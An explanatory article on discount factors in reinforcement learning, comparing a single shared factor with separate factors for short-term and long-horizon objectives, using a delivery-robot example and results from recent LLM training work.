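# Separate discount rates for short-term and long-horizon objectives in reinforcement learning

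## What a discount factor does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act over many steps. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards usually count for less. The agent multiplies each reward by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma), once for each step of delay.

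*AdaGamma* (2026), which proposes varying the discount factor with the agent's situation, notes that most systems combining reinforcement learning with neural networks use one fixed factor. This is awkward for an agent with some objectives that play out in seconds and others over months. Researchers have therefore asked whether each objective should have its own discount factor, and the answer depends largely on what the factor is for.

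### Rewards, policies and values

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a city. At each step, the agent controlling it observes a *state*, which consists of the robot's position, battery charge and wheel wear. The agent picks an *action*, here driving fast or gently, and then receives a reward and a new state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. Everything the agent cannot change at will, including the robot's own motors, belongs to the environment.

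If the state contains everything about the past that affects the future, the problem is a *Markov decision process*. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on how the designer describes the state, not on the world. If the designer left wheel wear out of the robot's state, the agent could not tell a new robot from one about to break down.

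The robot's three objectives are speed, long hardware life and safety. The standard theory allows only one reward per step, so the designer has to combine all three into a single number. The textbook does the same for a robot arm that should be quick and smooth. The arm receives +1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty at every step for jerky motion. Speed and smoothness are then part of the same reward, so they have the same discount factor.

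What the agent maximises is the expected *discounted return*,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. Everything after r₀ in the sum is just γ times the return from the next step, so values obey the *Bellman equation*:

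V(s) = E[ r₀ + γV(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over random outcomes. Most reinforcement learning relies on this equation because it reduces a problem about the whole future to a problem about one step. A better estimate for the next state gives a better estimate for the current one. The reduction works because each reward is discounted by the same factor γ relative to the one before it.

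### The effective horizon

An agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ). This value is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps ahead that the agent takes into account. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, and 0.999 gives 1,000. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight gradually decreases. At 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, and all later steps carry the rest.

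Discount factors that are close in value can give distant rewards very different weights. A reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its weight with a factor of 0.99 and 61% with a factor of 0.999. The horizon is measured in steps, not seconds, so its length in time depends on how often the agent acts. With a factor of 0.99, a controller that acts ten times a second has a horizon of about ten seconds, while one that acts once a minute has a horizon of about an hour and forty minutes.

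Suppose, for illustration, that each fast step earns the robot one extra unit of reward at once and leads to a repair that subtracts ten units 500 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the repair counts for 0.07 units now, so the agent drives fast. With a factor of 0.999 and everything else unchanged, it counts for about 6 units, so the agent drives gently. The agent's choice switches at a factor of about 0.9954.

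The textbook calls γ the "discount rate", but the economic usage of that term is clearer. In economics, a high discount rate means strong impatience and corresponds to a low discount factor.

### Four jobs for one number

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, list three uses of discounting: it encodes the agent's time preferences, models an unknown end time, and reduces error and variance from distant rewards. It also keeps infinite sums finite. The most important distinction among these uses is whether discounting belongs to the problem or is added by the designer as part of the solution method. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) make this distinction in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* and call the second kind artificial.

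A discount factor can express impatience that is part of the problem, as when someone wants a parcel today rather than tomorrow or could earn interest on money received now. A factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, or about 1% when γ is 0.99. Designers can also introduce impatience deliberately. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies discounting to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. With a factor close enough to 1, the best policy has the shortest responses among the policies that succeed most often. A lower factor could favour a policy that gives shorter responses but gets more answers wrong.

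The discount factor is also part of the problem when it represents a constant chance that the process ends. Suppose that at every step, for reasons outside the agent's control, the process stops with probability 1 − γ. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards then equals the expected discounted return. For example, a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% risk per step that someone switches the robot off. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that this interpretation fails when the risk depends on states or actions, as it does for a robot that is more likely to wreck itself when it drives fast.

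Without discounting, an endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, and an agent cannot rank two infinite totals. Any discount factor γ below 1 keeps the total finite, provided the rewards are bounded. It also makes the Bellman equation a *contraction*, which means that each time a program applies the equation to its estimates of the best achievable values, the largest error shrinks to at most γ times its former size. Repeated application therefore converges to the correct values from any starting guess, though slowly when γ is close to 1. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in the error takes 459 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999.

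Lowering the discount factor can reduce noise in value estimates. A reward far in the future depends on many chance events in between, so estimates of it vary widely from one trial to the next. A lower factor gives distant rewards less weight, which makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several temporal-difference methods, lowering the factor is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting accidents in its data. Temporal-difference methods learn by moving each value estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. How much the lower factor helped depended strongly on the data, including how much of it there was.

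Other studies have found the same trade-off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), in which an agent learns to adjust the settings of an evolutionary search algorithm, reports that larger discount factors made planning far ahead easier but learning less stable. Dewanto and Gallagher trained a standard algorithm, Q-learning, on a small navigation grid with a range of factors. A factor of about 0.83, which corresponds to a horizon of some six steps, was enough to recover the policy with the best long-run average reward. Higher factors slowed learning, and lower ones led to worse policies. This threshold depends on the grid and its rewards, not on a preference for earlier rewards. They also found that it varies between environments, even within one family.

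The discount factor in a working system may not express anyone's preference. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that lowering it commonly makes neural-network agents more stable even when the stated objective has no discounting, and that this makes it unclear what the factor is supposed to be. Part of the confusion comes from a difference between fields. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who try to recover people's preferences from data, with engineers, who take the objective as given and look for a good policy. Economists therefore naturally see a discount factor as something to find out, while engineers can easily see it as one more setting to tune.

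The four jobs of a discount factor differ in whether they justify separate factors. If the robot might be scrapped at any moment, scrapping would end its speed rewards, repair bills and collisions together, so this risk supports one common factor, except for harm that outlasts the robot. Any set of factors below 1 keeps the sums finite, so that job favors neither common nor separate factors. Noise could justify separate factors even if the owner is equally patient about everything, because wear is harder to predict than speed. A separate factor expresses what somebody wants only when discounting represents impatience. Much of the later disagreement about separate discount rates arises because authors have different jobs in mind.

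### Time consistency

An agent is *time-consistent* if the plan it considers best now is still the one it considers best when the later steps arrive. People are often time-inconsistent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

Let the *discount function* d(t) be the weight an agent gives to a reward t steps ahead. Discounting with a single factor, which researchers call exponential or geometric, cannot produce such a reversal:

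d(t) = γᵗ

d(t + 1)/d(t) = γ, whatever t is

A constant discount factor reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each extra step of delay, whether that step comes in a minute or in a year. An agent choosing between $100 and $110 a day later waits for the $110 if its daily factor is above 0.909 and takes the $100 if it is lower, whether the $100 is available now or in a year.

Lattimore and Hutter extended a result published by the economist Robert Strotz in 1955 to prove that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent form of discounting that depends solely on the delay from the present. Hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1/(1 + kt), is not time-consistent. Rules tied to the calendar can also be time-consistent. For example, an agent that counts every reward equally up to a fixed date, and none after it, never changes its plan.

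Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts rewards in full for two steps and ignores everything beyond. It can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as it waits. At every step, its best plan is to wait and collect at the next one, so it never collects anything. Given the same choice, an agent that discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.9 takes the 3/4.

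Exponential discounting with a fixed factor below 1 also guarantees that a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal *stationary policy*, a rule that picks actions from the current state alone, regardless of the time or the history. At least one such policy is deterministic, by a classical theorem that *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates for a more general setting. A stationary policy can be optimal because the agent faces the same future from a given state whenever it gets there. With a known deadline, the best action can also depend on how much time is left. In Dewanto and Gallagher's example, a basketball shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds.

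The optimal stationary policy still depends on γ. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the result that the range of factors from 0 up to 1 splits into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal stationary policy. The robot's problem has two segments, with the border near 0.9954. Raising γ need not change behaviour steadily in one direction. In an example from *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), one action is best for factors up to 1/4, stops being best somewhere above that, and is best again from 1/2 onwards.

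### Two senses of "long-horizon objective"

People call an objective long-horizon for two different reasons, and the robot has an objective of each kind. Its hardware objective is long-horizon because the consequences arrive late. The repair bill comes 500 steps after the fast driving that caused it. But repairs and late parcels both cost the operator money, and the operator may be equally impatient about both costs. A single discount factor close to 1 would then represent the operator's preferences correctly, although learning from such a distant and noisy signal would still be difficult in practice.

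Safety is nearly the reverse. A collision caused by fast driving usually follows within a few steps. A collision two steps ahead has a weight of 0.98 at a factor of 0.99 and 0.998 at a factor of 0.999, so whether the robot brakes for a pedestrian depends on the size of the penalty and hardly at all on the choice of factor. Safety is long-horizon in the other sense, because its owner (the person or body whose interest the objective represents) is less impatient about it. A customer may care a great deal whether a parcel comes today or next week, but few people would accept that an injury 500 steps from now matters 0.7% as much as an injury today, as a factor of 0.99 implies.

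That difference in patience matters when an action trades a gain now against harm later. Suppose the robot can save a few minutes by skipping a brake inspection, which raises the risk of a collision 500 steps later. If 0.99 is the right factor for parcels and 0.999 is right for injuries, no single factor is right for both, however well the agent learns. One direct response is the summed criterion, which adds up several returns, each with its own factor. An operator who cares only about the repair bill doesn't have this conflict. If the robot wears out because someone set the factor at 0.99, the factor was too low for what the operator wanted.

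## Keeping one discount factor for every objective

The simplest way to handle objectives with different horizons is to keep the same discount factor and change the rewards. The designer can increase the penalty for needing repairs if the robot neglects its hardware, or penalize it for time taken if it works too slowly. Two theoretical arguments also favour a single factor. One is that rules of consistent choice imply something close to it, and the other is that the discount factor is not part of the objective.

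### The argument from rational choice

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans became the first to derive discounted utility from basic conditions on preferences. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to agents that act repeatedly under uncertainty.

Pitis's agent ranks *prospects*. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy for everything that follows, so it covers all the ways things might turn out. The ranking may not depend on the time or on how the agent reached the state. It must also satisfy seven axioms:

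- Four are the usual axioms of expected utility theory. They guarantee that a number U, the utility, can represent the ranking, and that a gamble is worth the average utility of its outcomes.
- A fifth makes the agent indifferent between two policies that lead to identical behaviour.
- The sixth, *dynamic consistency*, is a form of time consistency. The agent must rank plans for what follows an action the same way before the action as after it.
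- The seventh says that what the agent does in the very distant future makes a vanishing difference to utility.

A Bellman equation follows from these axioms. Take a state s and an action a. Before the action, U ranks the plans that could follow it. After the action, the expected utility of the next state ranks the same plans. By dynamic consistency the two rankings agree, even on gambles between plans. Two utility functions that agree on all gambles can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. One must therefore be a constant plus a positive multiple of the other:

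U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[ U(s′, Π) ]

Here Π is the plan to follow after the action. The constant R(s, a) serves as the reward and the multiplier Γ(s, a) as the discount factor.

This is a serious argument against separate factors. Γ multiplies the utility of the whole future, so parcels, repairs and injuries can't each have a different multiplier. The designer can add objectives into one ordinary reward if they share a discount factor, but not in general if their factors differ, as Pitis (2023) later proved in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Anyone who wants separate factors has to give up one of the axioms or let the reward depend on more than the current state and action.

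But the axioms do not support the usual practice of fixing one number. Γ can vary with the state and the action, and it can even exceed 1 in places, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. Pitis gives the example of a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back. Staying on the high path for ever has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps. With a fixed factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit those routes would make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No other fixed factor below 1 works either, although the preferences satisfy all seven axioms.

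A fixed factor can still produce the right behaviour. For any preferences that satisfy the axioms and any γ below 1, Pitis constructs a reward function that makes the truly optimal policy optimal for the discounted problem too:

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ · E[ U\*(s′) ]

Suppose a designer sets the reward to U\*(s, a), the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, minus the discounted value of the next state. When the agent adds that discounted value back, the two γ terms cancel and U\*(s, a) remains. This is the best formal support for the idea that a designer can keep the discount factor and adjust the rewards. But writing down this reward requires knowing U\*, and anyone who knows U\* has already solved the problem. The construction also guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. It can rank two imperfect policies in the wrong order, and most trained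 agents have imperfect policies.

### Adjusting the size of the reward

The practical argument for a single discount factor does not depend on axioms. A repair differs from a parcel delivery in its timing and cost, and a Markov decision process can already represent both. The environment model tracks wear until something breaks, and the reward includes the cost of the repair. A single discount factor is therefore enough for an operator who is equally impatient about all costs.

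A single discount factor causes difficulty when the owner is more patient about some objectives than others. Suppose the owner wants speed discounted at 0.99 and repair costs at 0.999, but the agent uses 0.99 for both. Multiplying all repair costs by about 92 gives a repair 500 steps away the weight the owner wants. The table shows what the same multiplier does to repairs at other delays.

| Delay of the repair | Weight the owner wants | Agent's weight, unscaled | Agent's weight, scaled by 92 | Result |
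|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.905 | 0.366 | 34 | about 37 times too much |
| 500 steps | 0.606 | 0.0066 | 0.606 | correct |
| 1,000 steps | 0.368 | 0.00004 | 0.004 | about 92 times too little |

The right multiplier for a delay of D steps is (0.999/0.99)^D, which doubles with about every 77 steps of added delay, so a single multiplier works only if the delay is fixed.

The errors are large enough to change what the robot does. Suppose again that a fast step earns one unit at once. If it also causes a half-unit repair 100 steps later, the owner counts that repair as 0.45 units and wants the robot to drive fast, but the agent with scaled costs counts it as 17 units and drives slowly. If the fast step instead causes a 100-unit failure 1,000 steps later, the owner counts that failure as 37 units and wants gentle driving, but the agent counts it as 0.4 units and drives fast.

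A better method is to penalize wear when it happens. If the designer can predict that a fast step leads to a ten-unit repair 500 steps later, the agent can receive an immediate penalty of 6.1 units, which is the repair discounted at the owner's rate. Because the penalty is immediate, the discount factor of 0.99 doesn't distort it. If the delay varies, the designer can average the owner's discount weight over the possible delays. This method is demanding because the designer has to know how driving leads to repairs before the agent has learned anything.

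Immediate charges also leave some decisions wrong. Suppose the robot can stop for a service that loses five units of speed but prevents 0.01 units of wear at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.999, the savings are worth ten units, so the owner wants the service. At 0.99 they are worth one unit, so the agent skips it. The designer has set the right charge for each unit of wear, but the agent discounts future charges too steeply.

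### Raising the factor for everything

The designer can instead give every objective the owner's higher factor. With 0.999 throughout, repairs count as the owner wishes, but the robot has less incentive to deliver quickly. Delivering 100 steps late reduces the discounted task reward by about 10%, compared with 63% at a factor of 0.99.

Raising the discount factor also makes learning harder. Dewanto and Gallagher collect results for several families of algorithms in which the error, or the amount of data needed, grows with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). One reason is that the agent has to carry information about a reward back through more states. Another is that the length of a run becomes more random. If γ is read as the chance of surviving each step, the length has a mean of 1/(1 − γ) and a variance of γ/(1 − γ)², so moving from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the mean ten times larger and the variance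 about a hundred times larger. Dewanto and Gallagher also cite a variant of Q-learning whose data needs do not depend on γ in a particular type of environment. But for most algorithms in use, a designer who raises the factor for the sake of the hardware makes the speed objective harder to learn as well.

Defenders of a single factor can reasonably reply that an explicit time penalty creates urgency. Suppose a delivery earns one unit and the robot loses 0.0057 units for every step until it arrives. At a factor of 0.999, a delivery that takes 100 steps is worth 37% of an immediate one, the same as at 0.99 without the penalty. As with the repair multiplier, though, the match holds at only one delay. If a delivery would take more than about 160 steps, the penalties outweigh the reward, and an agent that could end them by abandoning the parcel would do so. At a factor of 0.99 with no penalty,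 a late delivery always has some positive value.

A declining reward avoids this. If the reward for a parcel falls by about 0.9% for each step since the customer ordered it, the decline and the factor of 0.999 together give the same weight as a factor of 0.99 at every delay. The agent only needs to observe the order's age. Because the decline starts when the order is placed rather than at the present moment, it does not reduce the value of parcels that customers will order next week. For a delivery company, that is arguably a better description of urgency than a low discount factor. When the urgency concerns a particular task with a clear start, a single high factor with a well-chosen reward can be enough.

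### Average reward as the real aim

A more radical defence of the single factor is that it should not represent anyone's patience. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) makes this case for *continuing tasks*, which have no natural end, such as routing internet traffic or delivering parcels day after day.

An optimal policy is usually defined as one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state. But a neural network cannot represent every policy, and among those it can represent, one might do better from states in the city centre and another from states in the suburbs. The definition then doesn't rank either above the other. To choose between them, the designer needs a single score for each policy.

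A natural score is the average of the discounted values of all states, with each state weighted by the share of time the agent spends there. Let r̄ be the policy's average reward per step in the long run. An agent that starts in a state drawn according to those shares can expect r̄ at every step, so its expected return is

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

When each policy is scored by its discounted value averaged over the states it visits in the long run, the discount factor γ multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. A designer who accepts this score is maximising average reward, and γ is only a setting of the algorithm.

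Common algorithms do not maximise this score, however. Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately, and those choices do depend on γ. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loop in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. Waiting gives the higher average, but an agent with a low discount factor takes the smaller reward. If the larger reward comes five steps after the smaller one would have, the agent starts to prefer waiting once the factor exceeds about 0.87. A factor close enough to 1 always gives the best average, but the designer does not know in advance how close is enough. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend algorithms that maximise average reward directly.

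Average reward works well for protecting the robot's hardware, because a repair counts in full however late it comes. Speed still matters, because time spent on one parcel is time not spent on the next. Suppose a fast delivery takes 100 steps, a gentle one takes 120, and each earns one unit. If the fast delivery causes 0.1 units of wear, it earns a net 0.0090 units per step against 0.0083 for the gentle one, so the robot should hurry. If it causes 0.2 units, the fast rate falls to 0.0080 and the robot should slow down. The problem itself determines how much time is worth, so nobody has to choose a discount factor or a time penalty.

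Average reward penalizes a delay only if other work is waiting. A customer may need a medicine within the hour even though the robot has nothing else to deliver, and average reward cannot represent this urgency unless the designer adds a penalty for lateness.

Rare events are a more serious problem for safety. Dewanto and Gallagher note that average reward ignores anything earned in states the agent visits only finitely often. By the same reasoning, a collision that happens only once does not lower the average, however bad it is, because any single loss averages out to zero over an infinite run. Collisions that recur at a steady rate do lower it. For tasks that end, the usual model adds a final state that gives zero reward forever, so every policy has an average reward of zero. Dewanto and Gallagher address this by modelling the restart explicitly, so that episodes repeat forever.

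Average reward also treats all objectives alike, because it drops both the 0.99 discount factor for speed and the 0.999 for repairs and discounts neither objective. This does no harm if the owner has no real preference for earlier rewards, but otherwise it gives them a different objective from the one they asked for.

### Current practice in training language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning mostly use a single discount factor of 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that nearly all training frameworks use this value and that researchers rarely explore others. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training usually gives one reward at the end, for example for a correct answer. Because every response ends, the sum of rewards stays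 finite without discounting. But a correct answer then gets the same reward after 100 tokens as after 10,000, so any incentive to answer in fewer tokens has to come from something other than the discount factor.

Pressure to keep responses short usually comes from the reward. The survey describes three methods that apply it. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and tightens the limit each training round. DAPO subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the overrun. LCPO states a token budget in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it.

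Agents that use tools have to economise on more than tokens. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Cursor trained a coding agent with a penalty on a weighted mix of tokens, tool calls and turns. If x is that total effort, the penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the curvature. The cost of one more unit of effort is (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as x grows. Extra effort therefore costs most on easy tasks, where users notice it most, and the agent can still work for a long time on hard ones. Cursor found that the agent learned to make several tool calls in parallel. Exponential discounting has a similar shape, since each further step of delay removes less of the reward than the one before, but Cursor's designers could choose the curve without changing how the agent values anything else.

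Other developers penalize elapsed time. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a reward that falls as task completion time rises relative to a reference time, added to separate rewards for performance and for good intermediate behaviour. The number of steps would be a poor measure of time, because two agents can do the same work at very different speeds depending on whether they run tools one after another or in parallel. *Timely Machine* (2026) likewise counts the time spent on both the model's writing and its tool calls, and bases the reward on accuracy and the time used relative to a limit.

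These penalties have weights that someone must choose. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, derive the price of time from the average-reward idea instead. Their agents write programs that train machine learning models, and running one program can take far longer than running another. The aim is reward per unit of time, so the method gives each action the score

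r − ρ̂δ

where r is its reward, δ the time it took and ρ̂ an estimate of how much reward a unit of time could earn. The best achievable rate would be the right price, but nobody knows it before training. Tian and Yang estimate the rate of the best-scoring past attempts, use it as the price, and update it as the agent improves. In a simplified setting they prove that this process reaches the optimal rate if the estimates are exact. With a small language model and a fixed time budget, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 19.2% on a set of machine learning engineering tasks and by 85.7% on a task called NanoGPT.

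In current practice, a single discount factor with a time penalty works well when the reward comes at the end of a bounded task. This provides little evidence about how well the approach accounts for the robot's hardware, because most of these training runs include no penalty that arrives long after the task ends.

Developers also use a factor of 1 partly because of their training algorithms. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) explains that GRPO, a popular training method that compares several attempts at the same prompt, is hard to apply to each turn of a long interaction. Many developers therefore treat the whole interaction as one action, which fixes the factor at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly. Liu and colleagues trained a model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with a hint of "larger" or "smaller" after each guess, using an algorithm that allows other factors. Lower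 factors led to fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 that binary search needs. Developers who use GRPO often get a similar effect by adjusting the maximum number of turns.

A few researchers use discounting to shorten reasoning. *SHAPE* (2026) lowers the factor for longer segments of reasoning, with a proof that a correct solution still always earns more than an incorrect one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* applies a fixed factor per reasoning token, and its analysis shows how close discounting is to a small time charge. If a model succeeds with probability p and its successful responses have average length L, its discounted value for γ near 1 is approximately

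p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

Each extra token reduces a successful response's reward by a fraction of about 1 − γ. Even with a discount factor of 0.9999, a model that answers correctly 88% of the time using 200 tokens scores higher than one that answers correctly 90% of the time using 500.

The researchers lowered the discount factor as far as they could without losing accuracy in training. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's average response fell from 218 to 170 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 91%. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, responses from the larger model Phi-4 fell from 1,263 to 800 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 19%. Its accuracy fell by about one percentage point on another set of olympiad problems. The researchers treated the factor purely as a setting to tune, which is how Naik and colleagues argue it should be treated.

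Yet the training reward in these experiments used two discount factors. The researchers discounted the reward for a correct answer by the number of reasoning tokens and left the reward for correct formatting undiscounted. They wanted the model to reason briefly without losing its incentive to format the answer properly, and this approach achieved that.

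## Giving each objective its own discount factor

The robot's speed objective can have a discount factor of 0.99 and its hardware objective one of 0.999, without changing the rewards. Mathematicians worked out in the 1990s what an optimal policy looks like when objectives with different discount factors are combined. The best policy may take different actions in the same state at different times, and the usual ways of training separate critics can fail to find it.

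### The summed criterion

Suppose there are K objectives. Objective k has its own reward rₖ and its own discount factor γₖ, numbered so that γ₁ is the highest. The summed criterion scores a policy by adding up the separately discounted returns:

V = E[ Σₖ Σₜ γₖᵗ · rₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz set out the theory of problems with several discount factors in their 1994 paper *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*. In a later handbook chapter, *Mixed Criteria*, they explain why one problem may need several factors. A manufacturer's costs may fall as its workers gain experience, while the price of computing power falls at an unrelated rate. Systems with several unreliable parts, each failing at its own rate, lead to the same mathematics. More recently, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues defined their decision problem in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*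 with a discount factor for each objective.

Discount factors that differ between objectives are harder to handle than ones that differ between states. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how to replace state-dependent factors with a single one. The designer uses the highest factor, γmax, everywhere and makes the process end in state s with probability 1 − γ(s)/γmax. This method fails for separate objectives because ending the process stops all rewards at once, so one ending probability can't discount speed rewards by 1% per step and hardware rewards by 0.1%.

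Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak (2013), in *Multi-objective Discounted Reward Verification in Graphs and MDPs*, found a similar divide when they asked whether a policy can reach a target on every objective. An algorithm can answer this in polynomial time if the discount factors depend on the state. If they depend on the objective instead, the policy may need memory and randomisation, although it no longer needs memory after some number of steps.

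### Fast now, gentle later

Suppose the robot chooses at every step between driving fast and driving gently, and its choice doesn't affect later steps. A fast step earns 1 unit of speed reward, with a discount factor of 0.99. A gentle step earns 0.5 units of hardware reward, with a discount factor of 0.999.

Seen from the start, a fast step at time t is worth 0.99ᵗ and a gentle one 0.5 × 0.999ᵗ. Fast driving is worth twice as much at first, but its advantage shrinks by about 0.9% per step. After 77 steps gentle driving is worth more, and it stays ahead from then on. The best plan is therefore to drive fast for 77 steps and gently forever after:

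100 × (1 − 0.99⁷⁷) + 500 × 0.999⁷⁷ ≈ 54 + 463 = 517

Driving gently all the time is worth 500, and driving fast all the time is worth 100. A stationary policy that drives fast with probability p at every step is worth 100p + 500(1 − p), which is never more than 500. Every stationary policy, randomised or not, therefore falls at least about 17 units short of the best plan. This could not happen with a single discount factor, because a finite problem then always has an optimal stationary policy. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows more generally that, under the summed criterion, even a finite problem may have no stationary policy that comes close to the best value.

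The switch is easier to understand if each reward might stop permanently. Suppose the operator is not impatient, but the customer who pays for speed has a 1% chance of leaving for good at each step. The hardware reward has a 0.1% chance of stopping at each step, and the robot never finds out whether either has happened. After 77 steps, a fast step has a 46% chance of still being rewarded, and a gentle step has a 93% chance. The reward for gentle driving is half as large, so the expected rewards are almost equal, with gentle driving slightly ahead. A robot that could see that its customer was still there would not have this reason to slow down.

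### When the most patient objective takes over

Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, a student report supervised by Shwartz, gives a compact account of the proofs. The first step is to add the time to the state. In this augmented state, the designer can use the highest factor γ₁ for everything and let the other rewards fade:

r̃(s, t, a) = Σₖ (γₖ/γ₁)ᵗ · rₖ(s, a)

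For the robot, the single discount factor is 0.999. A gentle step always gives a reward of 0.5, and a fast step at time t gives about 0.991ᵗ. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so it has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time. The reward's dependence on time also fits Pitis's result that objectives with different discount factors require a reward that depends on more than the current state and action.

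The reward for fast driving declines like the parcel reward described earlier. The parcel reward's decline restarted with each order, but this one starts at the beginning of the plan, and fast driving never regains its value.

Because the time can grow forever, the augmented problem has infinitely many states. Feinberg and Shwartz showed that a planner can still solve it exactly if the original problem is finite. Some optimal policy is stationary from a certain step N onward. There is also a step N₁ after which an optimal policy takes only actions that are optimal for the most patient objective on its own. Carmon gives the formula:

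N₁ = the smallest n for which ε₁ > Σₖ₌₂ (γₖ/γ₁)ⁿ · Dₖ

- ε₁ is the cost of the cheapest mistake. It is the least that a single suboptimal action can take away from the most patient objective, if every later action is optimal for that objective.
- Dₖ is the most that is at stake in objective k: the gap between its best and worst achievable values, taken in the state where that gap is widest.
- (γₖ/γ₁)ⁿ is how far objective k has faded relative to the most patient one by step n.

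If an action at step n is wrong for the most patient objective, it reduces that objective's value by at least γ₁ⁿ · ε₁, discounted back to the start. Each other objective k can gain at most γₖⁿ · Dₖ from the action. Once the loss exceeds the sum of these maximum gains, the action cannot be part of an optimal plan. Dividing both sides of this inequality by γ₁ⁿ gives the formula.

In the example, one fast step lowers the hardware objective by 0.5 units, so ε₁ is 0.5. The speed objective can range from 0 to 100, so D₂ is 100. The formula then gives an N₁ of 586, far later than the actual switch after 77 steps. The formula gives such a high value because it allows for one fast step adding all 100 units of speed, when it adds only one.

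Even a loose bound is useful, because the planner can solve the hardware objective alone for everything after step 586 and then work backwards to the start. If it ignored the distant future instead, it would have to work backwards from a later step, because hardware rewards after step n are worth up to 500 × 0.999ⁿ, which falls below one unit only after 6,212 steps.

If several actions are equally good for the most patient objective, the next most patient one determines the choice, and so on. In the long run the objectives therefore have a strict order of priority, and the size of the rewards affects only how soon that order takes effect. If a gentle step earned 0.01 units instead of 0.5, the robot would still switch permanently to gentle driving after 509 steps, giving up a reward a hundred times larger at every step from then on.

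That may be what an operator wants for injuries. But if the operator gave the highest factor to scratched paint, the robot would eventually sacrifice every other objective to avoid scratching its paint. Under the summed criterion, a discount factor affects an objective's importance much more than it appears to.

The switch can also come very late. If the speed factor were 0.998 instead of 0.99, the robot would drive fast for 693 steps, and the bound would be 6,898. Carmon points out that a near-tie between policies for the most patient objective is another cause of delay. As γ₁ approaches a factor at which the optimal policy changes, the smallest loss from a mistake approaches zero and N₁ grows without limit, though slowly. With the robot's factors, making ε₁ a thousand times smaller adds about 763 steps to N₁.

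The strict order of priority depends on exponential discounting. Carmon tested whether it holds for other discount functions and found a counterexample. An agent can stay where it is and receive 6 per step on objective A, or take one step to move to a place that gives 8 per step on A and 100 per step on B. The weights at step t are (0.75ᵗ + 0.25ᵗ)/2 for A and 0.25ᵗ for B. Under the 0.75ᵗ term, staying and moving are worth exactly the same on A, so A's preference depends on the 0.25ᵗ term, which favours staying. B's weight shrinks at the same rate as that term, and moving gains much more on B than it loses on A. The best plan is therefore to move, even though A is discounted more slowly than B.

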